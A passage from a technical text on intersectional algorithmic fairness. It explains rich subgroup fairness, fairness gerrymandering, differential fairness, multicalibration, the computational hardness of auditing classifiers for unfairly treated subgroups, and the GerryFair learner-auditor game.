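| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every marginal group has the same approval rate as the whole population, so its disparity is zero, and a reduction with demographic-parity constraints on race and on sex would have nothing to correct. But each of the four intersections has a quarter of the applicants and a disparity of 1/2. Equalized-odds constraints on the same groups would also miss this. If repayment is a coin toss independent of race and sex, the true and false positive rates are 50% in every marginal group and either 0 or 100% in every intersection.

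Checking pairs of attributes does not solve the problem either. If we add a third trait, being over 40, the classifier could approve anyone who has an even number of the traits "black", "female" and "over 40". If the three traits are independent and each applies to half the applicants, every group defined by one or two of them has an approval rate of exactly 50%, but the eight combinations of all three have rates of either 0 or 100%.

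### The definition

A subgroup class G is a set of rules g that depend only on a person's protected attributes x. Each rule returns 1 for members of its group and 0 for everyone else. For demographic parity, let

α = P(g(x) = 1), the group's share of the population, and
β = |P(h(X) = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | g(x) = 1)|, its disparity.

The classifier h satisfies rich subgroup fairness at level γ if

α·β ≤ γ for every g in G.

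In the gerrymandering example, α·β is 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8, for each intersection, so the classifier fails at any γ below 0.125. In the first bank's data, group b had 25% of the borrowers and a disparity of 0.225, so its α·β is about 0.056. For group a, 0.75 × 0.075 gives the same value. A group and its complement always have the same α·β, because it equals α(1 − α) times the gap between their approval rates.

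For false positive rates, α is the share of the population that belongs to the group and has label 0, and β is the difference between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate. Group b's defaulters were 10% of the bank's borrowers, and their false positive rate was 12 percentage points below the overall rate, so α·β is 0.012. This version suits cases where a positive decision is a burden, such as labelling a defendant a likely reoffender. Kearns and colleagues call this version equal opportunity, although Hardt and colleagues had used that name for equal true positive rates.

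The right value of γ depends on how many people get a positive decision. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, prove that for demographic parity α·β equals the approval rate times the refusal rate times the difference between the group's share of approved people and its share of refused people. That difference is at most 1, so α·β cannot exceed the product of the two rates, which is at most 0.25. If an employer hires 1% of applicants, the maximum is 0.0099. Every rule that hires 1% of applicants therefore passes at γ = 0.01, including one that hires only white men.

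### Conjunctions and linear threshold rules

A conjunction is a rule such as "black and female". With d yes-or-no attributes, 2^d conjunctions specify every attribute, and these are called full intersections. If a conjunction may leave attributes out, each attribute has three options (require yes, require no or ignore it), so there are 3^d conjunctions. These include the marginal groups and one trivial group, the whole population.

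| Attributes | Full intersections | All conjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 387 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 206 trillion |

To protect both full intersections and larger groups, G has to contain both, because a classifier can pass on every full intersection and still fail on a larger group. Suppose a lender records ten independent, evenly split attributes, including sex, and approves every man and refuses every woman. Each of the 1,024 full intersections has an α·β of about 0.0005, so the lender passes at γ = 0.001 if G contains only those intersections. For women as a whole, α·β is 0.25, the highest possible value. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) makes the same point with two attributes and 40 people.

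A linear threshold rule gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose weighted total reaches a cutoff. These rules can express any conjunction. For example, with a weight of 1 each for "black" and "female", a cutoff of 2 selects black women. Threshold rules can also use a person's age without dividing it into bands, and define groups such as "people with at least three of these six traits".

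Such groups can expose unfairness that conjunctions miss. In a version of the gerrymandering example with six independent, evenly split traits, suppose the classifier approves anyone who has an even number of them. Every conjunction that leaves out a trait has zero disparity, and each conjunction that specifies all six has an α·β of 1/64 × 1/2, or about 0.008. The classifier therefore passes at γ = 0.01 if G contains only conjunctions. But people with at least three of the traits make up 66% of applicants and are approved 38% of the time. Their α·β is 0.078, so the classifier fails if G contains all linear threshold rules.

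Němeček and colleagues still prefer conjunctions because a linear rule can combine parts of several subgroups, which makes it harder to say who is worst off and to design a remedy for them. Conjunctions also form a smaller class, which constrains the classifier less, so the classifier can be more accurate.

### Why G cannot contain every group

Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies, so if G contained every possible set of people, no useful classifier could satisfy the fairness constraint. The problem is even simpler for demographic parity, because the people a classifier approves form a group with a 100% approval rate. In the first bank's records, that group has an α·β of 0.725 × 0.275, or 0.199. The rules in G can use only protected attributes, but if those attributes are detailed enough to tell everyone apart, the rules can pick out exactly this group.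 Kearns and colleagues call this overfitting a fairness constraint.

They therefore limit the VC dimension of G. This is the largest number of people that the rules in a class can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. It is d for conjunctions of d yes-or-no attributes and d + 1 for linear threshold rules. With probability at least 1 − δ over a random sample of m records, the following holds for every h in H and every g in G at once:

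|α·β in the sample − α·β in the population| ≤ Õ( √( [(VC(H) + VC(G))·log m + log(1/δ)] / m ) ).

An auditor needs on the order of (VC(H) + VC(G))/ε² records, ignoring logarithmic factors, to estimate α·β to within ε. If G contained every group and no two people had the same attributes, G's VC dimension would be at least the number of people in the sample, and the bound would be useless.

The number of groups has little effect on how much data an audit needs. An auditor may want to estimate the share of people who are in a particular group and are approved by a fixed classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 records are enough for an estimate within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence. About 117,000 records, only six times as many, are enough to do this for all 387 million conjunctions of 18 attributes at once. Computing time is a separate problem,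 because probably no algorithm finds the worst-treated group efficiently in every case.

### What the size weighting protects

Suppose a group with 1% of the population has an approval rate 40 points below the overall rate. Its α·β is 0.004. Half the population with a gap of just 1 point has a higher α·β, 0.005. Any γ between those two numbers lets the 40-point gap pass and rejects the 1-point gap. At γ = 0.005, the limits on disparity are:

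| Group's share of the population | Largest disparity allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 1% | 50 points |
| 0.5% or less | no limit |

One defense of this weighting is that α·β is proportional to the number of people a disparity affects. Among 10,000 applicants, the small group gets 40 fewer approvals than it would at the overall rate, and the large group gets 50 fewer.

Kearns and colleagues give a statistical reason instead. A group with one member always has an approval rate of 0 or 100%, so it tends to have a large disparity however good the classifier is. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives an example in which an algorithm sorts n people into two clusters. A one-person subgroup has an unweighted gap of 1, the largest possible when the clusters are equally big, but a weighted gap of only 1/n. Groups of 100 have the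 same problem to a lesser degree. If a group of 100 is drawn from a sample of 10,000 and its approval rate is near 50%, that rate has a standard error of about 5 points. Multiplying by α, here 0.01, reduces the error to 0.05 points.

However, this argument doesn't justify weighting by the group's full size. The standard error of a group's rate shrinks with the square root of its size, so multiplying the disparity by √α would be enough to make the noise about equal for all groups. With that weight, the small group in the example would score 0.04 and the large one 0.007. The evidence of unfairness is also much stronger for the small group. In 10,000 records, a 40-point gap for 100 people is about eight standard errors from zero, while a 1-point gap for 5,000 people is about two. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes statistical tests that account for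 each group's size in this way, rather than multiplying by its share.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that the weighting neglects the minorities who most need protection. In their example, a classifier approves 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The minority's α·β is 0.175 if it makes up half the population, 0.063 if it makes up 10%, and 0.007 if it makes up 1%, although the classifier treats the minority the same way in each case. On the Adult census data, they find that α·β tends to rise with a group's size, so the smallest groups are unlikely to determine whether a classifier passes. They compare the definition to total utilitarianism, under which a gain for many people can outweigh a loss for a few, but they don't reject it altogether.

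Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a fairness standard should at least not be lower for disadvantaged groups. They also argue that weighting by group size lets a company look fairer by leaving a minority out of its data. Suppose a model is 15% accurate for a minority and 85% accurate overall. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the company collects more records and the minority's share rises to 20%, the gap becomes 0.14 (misprinted in the paper as 0.014), assuming neither accuracy changes. This incentive is avoidable because the definition uses shares of the population, which an auditor can often take from a census, but the standard is still lower for groups that really are small.

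Reducing γ helps small groups but requires much more data. To keep the disparity of a 1% group within 5 points, γ has to be 0.0005, which also limits the gap to 0.1 points for a group containing half the population. Estimating to that precision takes 400 times as many records as in the Hoeffding calculation above, or about 47 million for 18 attributes.

### Which attributes, and how many

The definition leaves the choice of protected attributes to the user. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, describes this as a dilemma. If the user keeps adding attributes, the groups shrink until each contains one person. Thirty yes-or-no attributes give more than a billion intersections, many of which would have no members. But if the user stops earlier, the list of groups can be called arbitrary, just as a list with only race and sex can.

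Kong imagines a hiring algorithm that favors Asian men with work visas and degrees from the East Coast over Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from the West Coast. The difference might be a coincidence or it might call for protection, and the data do not show which. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) raises the same difficulty for ordinary survey categories. Six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations make 2,520 combinations, and it is unclear where to stop.

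Kearns and colleagues would stop dividing groups where the data no longer support reliable estimates. Kong replies that some groups are rare in the data because of the discrimination they face, so excluding them is itself a kind of gerrymandering. The attributes could instead be limited to those the law protects, but until fairly recently that list would have left out sexual orientation and gender identity. Data can also lack a category altogether. Kong cites a nonbinary traveler whom airport body scanners flag as a risk whether the operator presses "male" or "female". If a data set records only those two values, no rule in G can pick out nonbinary people.

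A rich subgroup class removes part of the arbitrariness, because once the bank has chosen its attributes, it doesn't have to guess which combinations matter. But the choice of attributes is still critical. Suppose the classifier approves people with an even number of traits, and the bank leaves one of those traits off its list. Every group that the remaining attributes define then has an approval rate of exactly 50%, so the classifier passes even at γ = 0.

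### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues propose an alternative with no size weight. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every two full intersections i and j and for each decision y,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(h(X) = y | i) / P(h(X) = y | j) ≤ e^ε.

At ε = 0 all the rates are equal. The four-fifths rule corresponds to ε = −ln 0.8, or about 0.223. In the example with approval rates of 80% and 10%, ε is ln 8, or about 2.08, whatever the size of the minority.

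Differential fairness is stricter than the four-fifths rule because it also compares refusals. In an admissions example, admission rates for the four combinations of race and gender range from 69% to 93%, a ratio of about 1.35. But the refusal rates for the lowest and highest groups are 31% and 7%, a ratio of 4.5, which makes ε 1.51. Even admission rates of 99% and 96% would give an ε of 1.39, because one group would be refused four times as often as the other.

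Protecting the full intersections also protects every larger group, which is an advantage over α·β. The approval rate for women is an average of the rates for black women, white women and so on, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. The ratio between two larger groups therefore can't exceed the worst ratio between full intersections. In the admissions example, ε is 0.23 for gender alone and 0.87 for race alone. With d yes-or-no attributes, a user has to check 2^d groups instead of 3^d. The lender who refuses every woman fails immediately.

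The disadvantage is that differential fairness needs enough data in each intersection, while subgroup fairness needs only enough overall, as Foulds (2019) writes in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*. To avoid rates of exactly zero in small groups, Foulds and colleagues can add a small constant to each count. If they add 1, a group whose only member was approved gets an estimated approval rate of 2/3, and an empty group gets 1/2. Němeček and colleagues object that with many attributes, the added constant determines the result.

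In a test on the Adult data, Foulds and colleagues trained separate neural networks with a penalty for violating each condition. A network with no penalty was 83.9% accurate with an ε of 1.65. Penalizing any ε above the four-fifths level reduced ε to 0.38 and accuracy to 82.3%. Penalizing α·β kept accuracy at 83.5% but left ε at 1.33. The ε penalty also reduced the largest α·β to 0.012, compared with 0.026 under the α·β penalty. But the network with the ε penalty lost more accuracy, so the comparison favors differential fairness less than it seems to.

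### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, independently developed a condition for predicted probabilities. A predictor is multicalibrated if, within every group S in a large class and for every predicted value v,

|v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v| ≤ a small tolerance.

About 70% of the people in S with a score of 0.7 should repay. The groups can depend on any features, not just protected ones.

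Suppose that black men and white women repay 80% of the time, and black women and white men 20% of the time. A score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated for each race and each sex, but it is off by 30 percentage points for every intersection. A multicalibrated predictor must give these groups scores close to 0.8 and 0.2. If the lender then approves everyone with a score above 0.5, the result is the gerrymandered classifier from the start of this section, which rich subgroup fairness is designed to prevent. Multicalibration protects people from inaccurate predictions, but it doesn't prevent unequal decisions based on accurate ones. Like equalized odds, it also depends on trusting the label.

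The training algorithm looks for a group whose members with a given score have an average outcome too far from that score. It shifts those people's scores to correct the error and repeats until it finds no more such cases. Each correction moves the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the process must end. For the same reason, multicalibration, unlike equal approval rates, is guaranteed to reduce accuracy very little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any chosen comparison set, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error that exceeds the best predictor's by at most six times the tolerance.

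Multicalibration gives no guarantee to groups below a minimum share of the population and applies the same tolerance to all others. Under α·β ≤ γ, protection instead weakens gradually as groups get smaller.

### Accuracy for each group

A group may care more about getting good predictions than about being treated the same as other groups. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) studies this goal, which requires the error in each group to be close to that of the best available predictor for that group. When groups overlap, this is achievable if each person counts equally in every group they belong to, but it can be impossible if each group's error is the plain average of its false positive and false negative rates, even when a good predictor exists for each group separately.

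Suppose that group A has 10 repayers and 90 defaulters, and group B has 90 repayers and 10 defaulters. Refusing a repayer raises A's false negative rate by 1/10, while approving a defaulter raises its false positive rate by only 1/90. For B, the increases are 1/90 and 1/10. If an applicant belongs to both groups and has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender should therefore approve them to keep A's error rates low, but refuse them to keep B's low.

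Himmelreich and colleagues suggest a minimum level of performance, such as 70% accuracy, for every group regardless of size. This is close to bounded group loss, a condition that Agarwal and colleagues' reduction for regression can already impose. But a minimum low enough for the hardest-to-predict group to meet may allow large gaps between groups, since accuracies of 71% and 95% would both pass a 70% minimum.

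## Why finding an unfairly treated subgroup is computationally hard

Auditing means searching a subgroup class G for a group that a given classifier treats unfairly. If G is small, the auditor can check every group. At a million groups per second, checking all 387 million conjunctions of 18 yes-or-no attributes takes about six and a half minutes. Each additional attribute triples the time, so checking all 206 trillion conjunctions of 30 attributes takes six and a half years.

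A court has also worried about the number of groups, in a case described by Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*. Five Black women sued General Motors, and the court refused to let them sue on behalf of Black women in particular. The judge was concerned that the number of protected classes would grow.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* shows that probably no algorithm can always find an unfairly treated subgroup in time polynomial in the number of attributes, even when the subgroups are defined by conjunctions. The argument starts by turning auditing into a learning problem.

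### An unfairly treated group predicts the decisions

Suppose a classifier h approves a share b of all people. A group g makes up a share α of the population and has an approval rate of b + d, where d is its signed disparity (β is the same number without the sign). Now use g to guess the decisions of h, by guessing "approved" for every member and "refused" for everyone else. The guess is right for members whom h approves and for non-members whom h refuses, so its accuracy is

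P(g = h) = P(g = 1, h = 1) + P(g = 0, h = 0)
= α(b + d) + [1 − α − b + α(b + d)]
= αb + (1 − α)(1 − b) + 2αd.

The bracket starts with everyone, subtracts the members and the approved people, and adds back the approved members, whom it has subtracted twice. If h approves exactly half of all people, the first two terms of the last line add up to 1/2 for any α, and

accuracy = 1/2 + 2αd.

In the gerrymandering example, h approves black men and white women. Black men have α = 1/4 and d = 1/2, so the formula gives an accuracy of 3/4. Counting confirms this, because the guess "h approves only black men" is right about three of the four groups and wrong only about white women. For black women, d is −1/2 and the accuracy is 1/4, so the opposite guess is right 3/4 of the time. Guessing by race alone or sex alone is right half the time.

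To find an unfairly treated group, the auditor can look for a rule in G that predicts h's decisions from the protected attributes better than chance. This is agnostic learning, with those decisions as the labels. The auditor doesn't need the other features that h uses, or even to know that they exist. To audit false positive rates, the auditor does the same using only people whose true label is 0.

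### The equivalence theorem

Theorem 3.2 of *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* makes this connection precise for two types of algorithm. Both must run in polynomial time and may fail with a small chosen probability.

A (γ, γ′) auditor must return a group with an α·β of at least γ′ whenever some group in G has an α·β of at least γ. If h is fair at level γ′, it must answer "fair". An (m, m′) weak agnostic learner must return a rule with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + m′ whenever some rule in G has an accuracy of at least 1/2 + m. The theorem says that, for classifiers that approve exactly half of all people and any small ε > 0:

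- a (γ/2, γ/2 − ε) auditor for G provides a (γ, γ/2 − ε) learner for G;
- a (γ, γ − ε) learner for G provides a (γ, (γ − ε)/2) auditor for G.

It also assumes that G contains the complement of every group, which is true of linear threshold rules and easy to work around for other classes. The first statement means that auditing is at least as hard as learning, so the known obstacles to learning also apply to auditing. The second means that an auditor can use any learner that works on the data at hand. Each direction loses a factor of about two because the proof uses inequalities. The exact formula avoids this loss, since a group has an α·β of γ exactly when the group or its complement, used as a rule, has an accuracy of 1/2 + 2γ.

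The first bank's rule shows why the condition that h approves half of all people matters. The rule approves 145 of the 200 borrowers, or 72.5%. The guess "h approves group a and refuses group b" is also correct for 145 borrowers, and the guess "h approves everyone" is equally accurate. A learner that maximizes accuracy therefore won't necessarily return group a, even though the group's α·β is 0.056.

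Weighting the records solves this problem. If each approval has weight 1/(2b) and each refusal has weight 1/(2(1 − b)), the two kinds of decision have equal total weight, and the weighted accuracy of g is

1/2 + αd / (2b(1 − b)).

For group a this is 0.64, compared with 0.5 for the guess that h approves everyone. The auditor now has a cost-sensitive classification problem like those the reductions send to their learners.

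### Conjunctions and threshold rules on arbitrary data

*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves the main hardness result that carries over to auditing. For any constant ε > 0, given a list of examples with yes-or-no attributes, it is NP-hard to find a linear threshold rule that labels a share 1/2 + ε of them correctly, even if some conjunction labels a share 1 − ε correctly. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would mean that P equals NP.

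In an audit with ε = 0.01, the labels are the decisions of h. Any pattern of labels can occur, because h may use features that the auditor doesn't see. In the hard cases, h must approve between 49% and 51% of people, since otherwise guessing the same decision for everyone would be right more than 51% of the time. A conjunction that predicts 99% of these decisions correctly therefore covers about half the population, and h approves at least about 98% of that group and refuses at least about 98% of everyone else. The group's α·β is over 0.24, out of a maximum of 0.25. Yet if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can be relied on to find any conjunction or linear threshold group with an α·β above 0.01.

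The proof encodes a puzzle called Label Cover as a set of positive and negative examples. In the puzzle, the solver assigns labels to points so that linked points get compatible labels. Every good solution corresponds to a simple rule that fits nearly all the examples. Feldman and colleagues construct the positive and negative examples to have matching averages and other low-order statistics, so a threshold rule that spreads its weight over many attributes can't distinguish them. A threshold rule that beats chance must therefore rely heavily on a few attributes, and those attributes give a partial solution to the puzzle.

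The difficulty comes from the 1% of exceptions. If a conjunction matched every decision, known algorithms would find it quickly, and they can also handle random exceptions. They fail when the exceptions can occur anywhere. The first nontrivial algorithm for agnostically learning conjunctions of n attributes takes roughly 2^√n steps, which is far fewer than the 3^n needed to check every conjunction but still more than any polynomial. The rule it returns is also more complicated than a conjunction or a linear threshold rule, so it doesn't directly give a group in G.

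Auditing can remain hard even when the auditor is allowed to return more complex groups. A polynomial threshold rule gives weights to products of attributes as well as to single ones, and its degree is the largest number of attributes in a product. A degree-2 rule, for example, can use age times income. Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010), in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions*, show that it is NP-hard to find a degree-2 rule that beats chance by any fixed margin, even if a linear threshold rule correctly classifies a share 1 − ε of the examples.

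For higher degrees, their proof relies on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns a version of Label Cover where the label at one end of a link determines the only acceptable label at the other end. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some labelling satisfies almost all the links from puzzles in which every labelling satisfies almost none. *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces using Polynomial Thresholds* (Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket, 2018) later proved NP-hardness for every fixed degree without the conjecture.

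These are all worst-case results. They show that any polynomial-time auditor must fail on some data sets, which the proofs construct from hard computational problems. They do not show that census or loan records have this structure. They also concern how the difficulty of auditing grows with the number of attributes, so they don't prevent an audit of race, sex and a few age bands, where the auditor can check every conjunction.

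Woodworth and colleagues showed earlier that training a fair classifier is computationally hard for just two groups, though checking a finished classifier is trivial in that case. Checking also becomes hard when the class of subgroups is rich.

### Auditing when the attributes are Gaussian

Hsu and colleagues ask whether auditing is easier when the protected attributes are independent and each follows a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Algorithms exist for agnostically learning linear threshold rules on such data, but most of them don't work with the equivalence theorem.

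One reason is that many of these learners guarantee only an error within a constant factor of the best possible. If membership in the best group predicts the decisions with an error of 0.45, a factor of two allows an error of 0.9, which makes the guarantee useless. Boosting, the usual way to turn a weak learner into a strong one, doesn't help because it reweights the data, and the reweighted data may no longer be Gaussian. Weighting approvals and refusals equally can also make the data non-Gaussian.

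Their solution is to fix the size of the group. In the formula

accuracy = αb + (1 − α)(1 − b) + 2αd,

only d can vary once α is fixed. Among groups of that size, the most accurate predictor is the group whose approval rate is furthest above the overall rate, and the least accurate is the group whose rate is furthest below it. The auditor runs the learner twice for each size, once on the decisions and once on the reversed decisions, and keeps the group with the largest α·β. It repeats this for a grid of sizes. Shifting a group's cutoff until its size matches a grid point changes α·β by at most twice the change in size, so a grid with steps of one percentage point loses at most 0.02.

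The method still needs a learner with a small additive error. Hsu and colleagues provide one only for linear threshold rules with a cutoff of zero, also called half-spaces through the origin. On standard normal data, each group defined by such a rule, such as everyone whose weighted total is above average, contains exactly half the population. For any ε, their algorithm finds a group whose disparity is within 2ε of the largest, so its α·β is within ε of the largest. The number of records it needs and its running time grow as d^poly(1/ε), where d is now the number of attributes, which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε.

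This is a theoretical advance, but it isn't a practical tool. Even if the exponent were only 1/ε, auditing 18 attributes with ε = 0.1 would take 18^10 records, or about 3.6 trillion, and would still allow an error of 20 percentage points in the disparity.

The auditor also can't assume that the data are Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues point to recent methods that test whether a data set has the properties that such algorithms need. If the data pass the test and the audit finds no unfair treatment, the auditor can certify that the classifier is fair to these groups, up to the algorithm's error. But yes-or-no attributes such as sex are not Gaussian, and Hsu and colleagues leave conjunctions, which they call more natural for auditing, to future work.

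### Unfairness hidden in stripes

Hsu and colleagues prove that auditing remains intractable even on Gaussian data if the cutoff can be any number. Their proof uses Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem from cryptography. Someone chooses a secret list of weights s. For each of many random lists x, they compute the weighted total s·x, add a little noise, and divide the result by a fixed number T. They then publish x and the remainder. The problem is to tell these remainders from random numbers.

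Now let x be a person's protected attributes, and let the classifier approve everyone whose remainder is at most T/2. Along the direction given by s, the classifier alternates between approving and refusing narrow stripes of the population. To an auditor who doesn't know s, the decisions look like coin tosses.

Yet some linear threshold groups have a higher or lower approval rate than the population. Suppose one group contains everyone with s·x above T/6 and another contains everyone with s·x below T/3. Together they cover the whole population, and their overlap, between T/6 and T/3, lies inside a stripe where the classifier approves nearly everyone. Adding the two groups' values of αd counts this overlap twice, so the sum is about half the overlap's share of the population. At least one group therefore has an α·β of about a quarter of that share or more.

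If the decisions were coin tosses, every group would have an α·β of zero. An auditor that could distinguish the two cases would solve LWE. If LWE is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time auditor is guaranteed to find a group with even 1/d, or 1/d^10, of the largest α·β. It also cannot guarantee an additive error slightly smaller than 1/√(log d). Both limits apply even if the auditor only has to detect whether an unfairly treated group exists, without identifying it.

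Learning with errors (LWE) is hard for a randomly chosen secret s, so anyone can generate hard cases by picking s at random. NP-hardness alone doesn't provide a way to do this. A lender could in principle use such a case to hide unfairness from every efficient auditor who sees only records and decisions, although an auditor who could read the lender's code might find s.

This argument needs a nonzero cutoff, so it left open whether groups whose boundary passes through the origin are easier to find. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that the same limits apply to them. The proof uses the same striped decisions but considers the group of everyone with s·x above zero. In this group, each stripe of approvals is followed by a stripe of refusals farther from zero. The normal curve falls with distance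 from zero, so the approved stripe contains slightly more people than the refused one.

The effect is small. If T is 0.2 standard deviations and the noise is negligible, the group's approval rate is about 52%, compared with 50% overall, so its α·β is about 0.01. Huang and Juba prove a general lower bound, which is about 0.005 in this case.

This hardness result is consistent with the 2024 algorithm, which handles exactly these groups in polynomial time, because that algorithm guarantees only a fixed error ε. In the hard cases, the hidden group's α·β shrinks as the number of attributes d grows, and eventually falls below any fixed ε. The algorithm can then return a group that is treated perfectly fairly and still meet its guarantee. To detect the hidden group, the auditor would have to reduce ε as d grows, which would increase the exponent in the running time d^poly(1/ε) and make it no longer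 polynomial.

Huang and Juba rule out polynomial-time algorithms with an additive error of 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c), for any c > 0, where d is the number of attributes. We can conclude little from this about an audit of 18 attributes. Ignoring the unknown constants, 1/√(ln d) is 0.59 for 18 attributes and 0.27 for a million. Both are above 0.25, the largest possible α·β, so the number of attributes at which the limit starts to matter depends on the constants.

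### The assumptions and the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Each of these results depends on an unproved assumption:

| Result | Unfairly treated group | Data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | Conjunction | Arbitrary, yes-or-no attributes | P ≠ NP |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, degree 2 | Linear threshold rule | Arbitrary, numerical attributes | P ≠ NP |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, any fixed degree | Polynomial threshold rule | Arbitrary, numerical attributes | Unique Games Conjecture |
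| Hsu and colleagues | Linear threshold rule | Gaussian | LWE takes nearly exponential time |
| Huang and Juba | Linear threshold rule with cutoff zero | Gaussian | LWE takes nearly exponential time |

P ≠ NP is still open, but most experts believe it. The Unique Games Conjecture is more controversial and also appears to be open, though hardness for polynomial threshold rules no longer depends on it. Under the LWE assumption, no algorithm solves LWE with d secret numbers in time 2^(d^c), for any c below 1. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, so it could be false even if P ≠ NP is true. The evidence for it is that an algorithm for LWE would also solve a problem about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the fastest known algorithm for that problem takes exponential time. In April 2026 Huang and Juba described the assumption as widely used and consistent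 with the state of the art.

In October 2026, AI systems refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables n. OpenAI's AI found a faster algorithm. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

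None of the results in the table assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the refutation doesn't contradict P ≠ NP or the Unique Games Conjecture, because 2^o(n) can still be much larger than any polynomial. But it does undermine any argument from these results and the hypothesis that auditing takes close to exponential time.

The new algorithms are also unlikely to make audits faster. Translating an audit directly into 3-SAT requires at least one variable per record. With 10,000 records, even an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps for n variables would need at least 2^100 steps, far more than the 206 trillion needed to check every conjunction of 30 attributes.

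The LWE assumption is more vulnerable because it also rules out a subexponential algorithm. A direct translation of LWE into 3-SAT uses on the order of d² variables, so a 3-SAT algorithm that takes time 2^o(n) would solve LWE in time 2^o(d²), a bound too weak to refute the assumption. But a 3-SAT algorithm that takes time 2^(n^0.4) would solve LWE in about 2^(d^0.8) and refute it. The 3-SAT refutation also weakens the argument that LWE is probably hard because researchers have long looked for a fast algorithm without finding one, since the same was true of 3-SAT.

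### Finding a group and ruling one out

Once someone has found an unfairly treated group, anyone can check the finding by counting. They need only the group's share of the population, its approval rate and the overall approval rate, and can estimate all three from a fresh sample. The check works the same way whether the group came from a complaint, a guess or a crude search.

Fairness has no such check. The claim that no group in G has an α·β above γ covers every group. For conjunctions, some true claims of this kind have no short proof unless NP = coNP, which most experts doubt. NP = coNP would mean that whenever the "yes" answers to a problem have short proofs, the "no" answers do too. So if an auditor finds no violation, the classifier may be fair or the search may have missed one.

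A heuristic auditor that uses linear regression can miss an unfairly treated subgroup. If it regresses the decisions in the gerrymandering example on race and sex, both coefficients are zero because neither attribute is correlated with the decision. The regression predicts a 50% chance of approval for everyone, so the auditor finds no unfairness, even though black men, a group that a linear threshold rule can pick out, have an α·β of 1/8. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* uses linear regression as its heuristic auditor.

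Adding the product of race and sex to the regression would reveal the pattern. But if the classifier approves people who have an even number of three particular traits, the auditor needs the product of all three. With 30 traits, there are over a billion products to consider.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* nevertheless suggests that heuristics may work in practice. Boosting, logistic regression and neural networks often learn accurate rules even though the worst-case problem is hard. The equivalence theorem applies to each data distribution separately, so a learner that succeeds on a bank's records can also audit them.

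Heuristic learners' success on other problems is a good reason to expect them to find many unfairly treated groups, but a weaker reason to trust them when they find none. A company that trains a classifier to predict sales can measure its accuracy and use it if it is good enough, without knowing whether a better one exists. But an auditor who declares a classifier fair is claiming that no better predictor of its decisions exists in G, and the learner's success elsewhere doesn't establish that.

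An exact search can show that a classifier is fair on the audited records. The auditor can write the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a commercial solver. The solver divides the possible groups into batches and discards a batch once it proves that no group in it can have an α·β above γ. If it discards every batch, the classifier is fair on those records. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but a solver that stops early can still report an upper limit on α·β.

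However, Hsu and colleagues warn against treating a solver's failure to find a group as proof that none exists. Commercial solvers are fast partly because they use rounded arithmetic and complicated shortcuts for discarding batches of candidates, and errors in either can make them miss a solution. Some solvers produce a checkable proof that no solution exists, but making them as fast as commercial ones is still a research problem.

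## GerryFair's game between a learner and an auditor

GerryFair, the code accompanying *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, trains a classifier under rich subgroup fairness, which limits the disparity β of every group in a large class G, weighted by the group's size α. Like exponentiated gradient, it looks for the equilibrium of a two-player game. Its second player is an auditor that finds the worst-treated group and puts the whole penalty on it, rather than setting a penalty for every group.

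### Too many multipliers to update

Exponentiated gradient keeps a score for every constraint and updates all of them in every round. With 30 yes-or-no attributes there are 206 trillion conjunctions, and each needs two constraints, one for a rate that is too low and one for a rate that is too high. At eight bytes each, the 412 trillion scores would fill about 3.3 petabytes. At a million updates per second, one round would take 13 years. The number of rounds is much less of a problem, since its upper limit would be about 21 times the limit for two groups under demographic parity.

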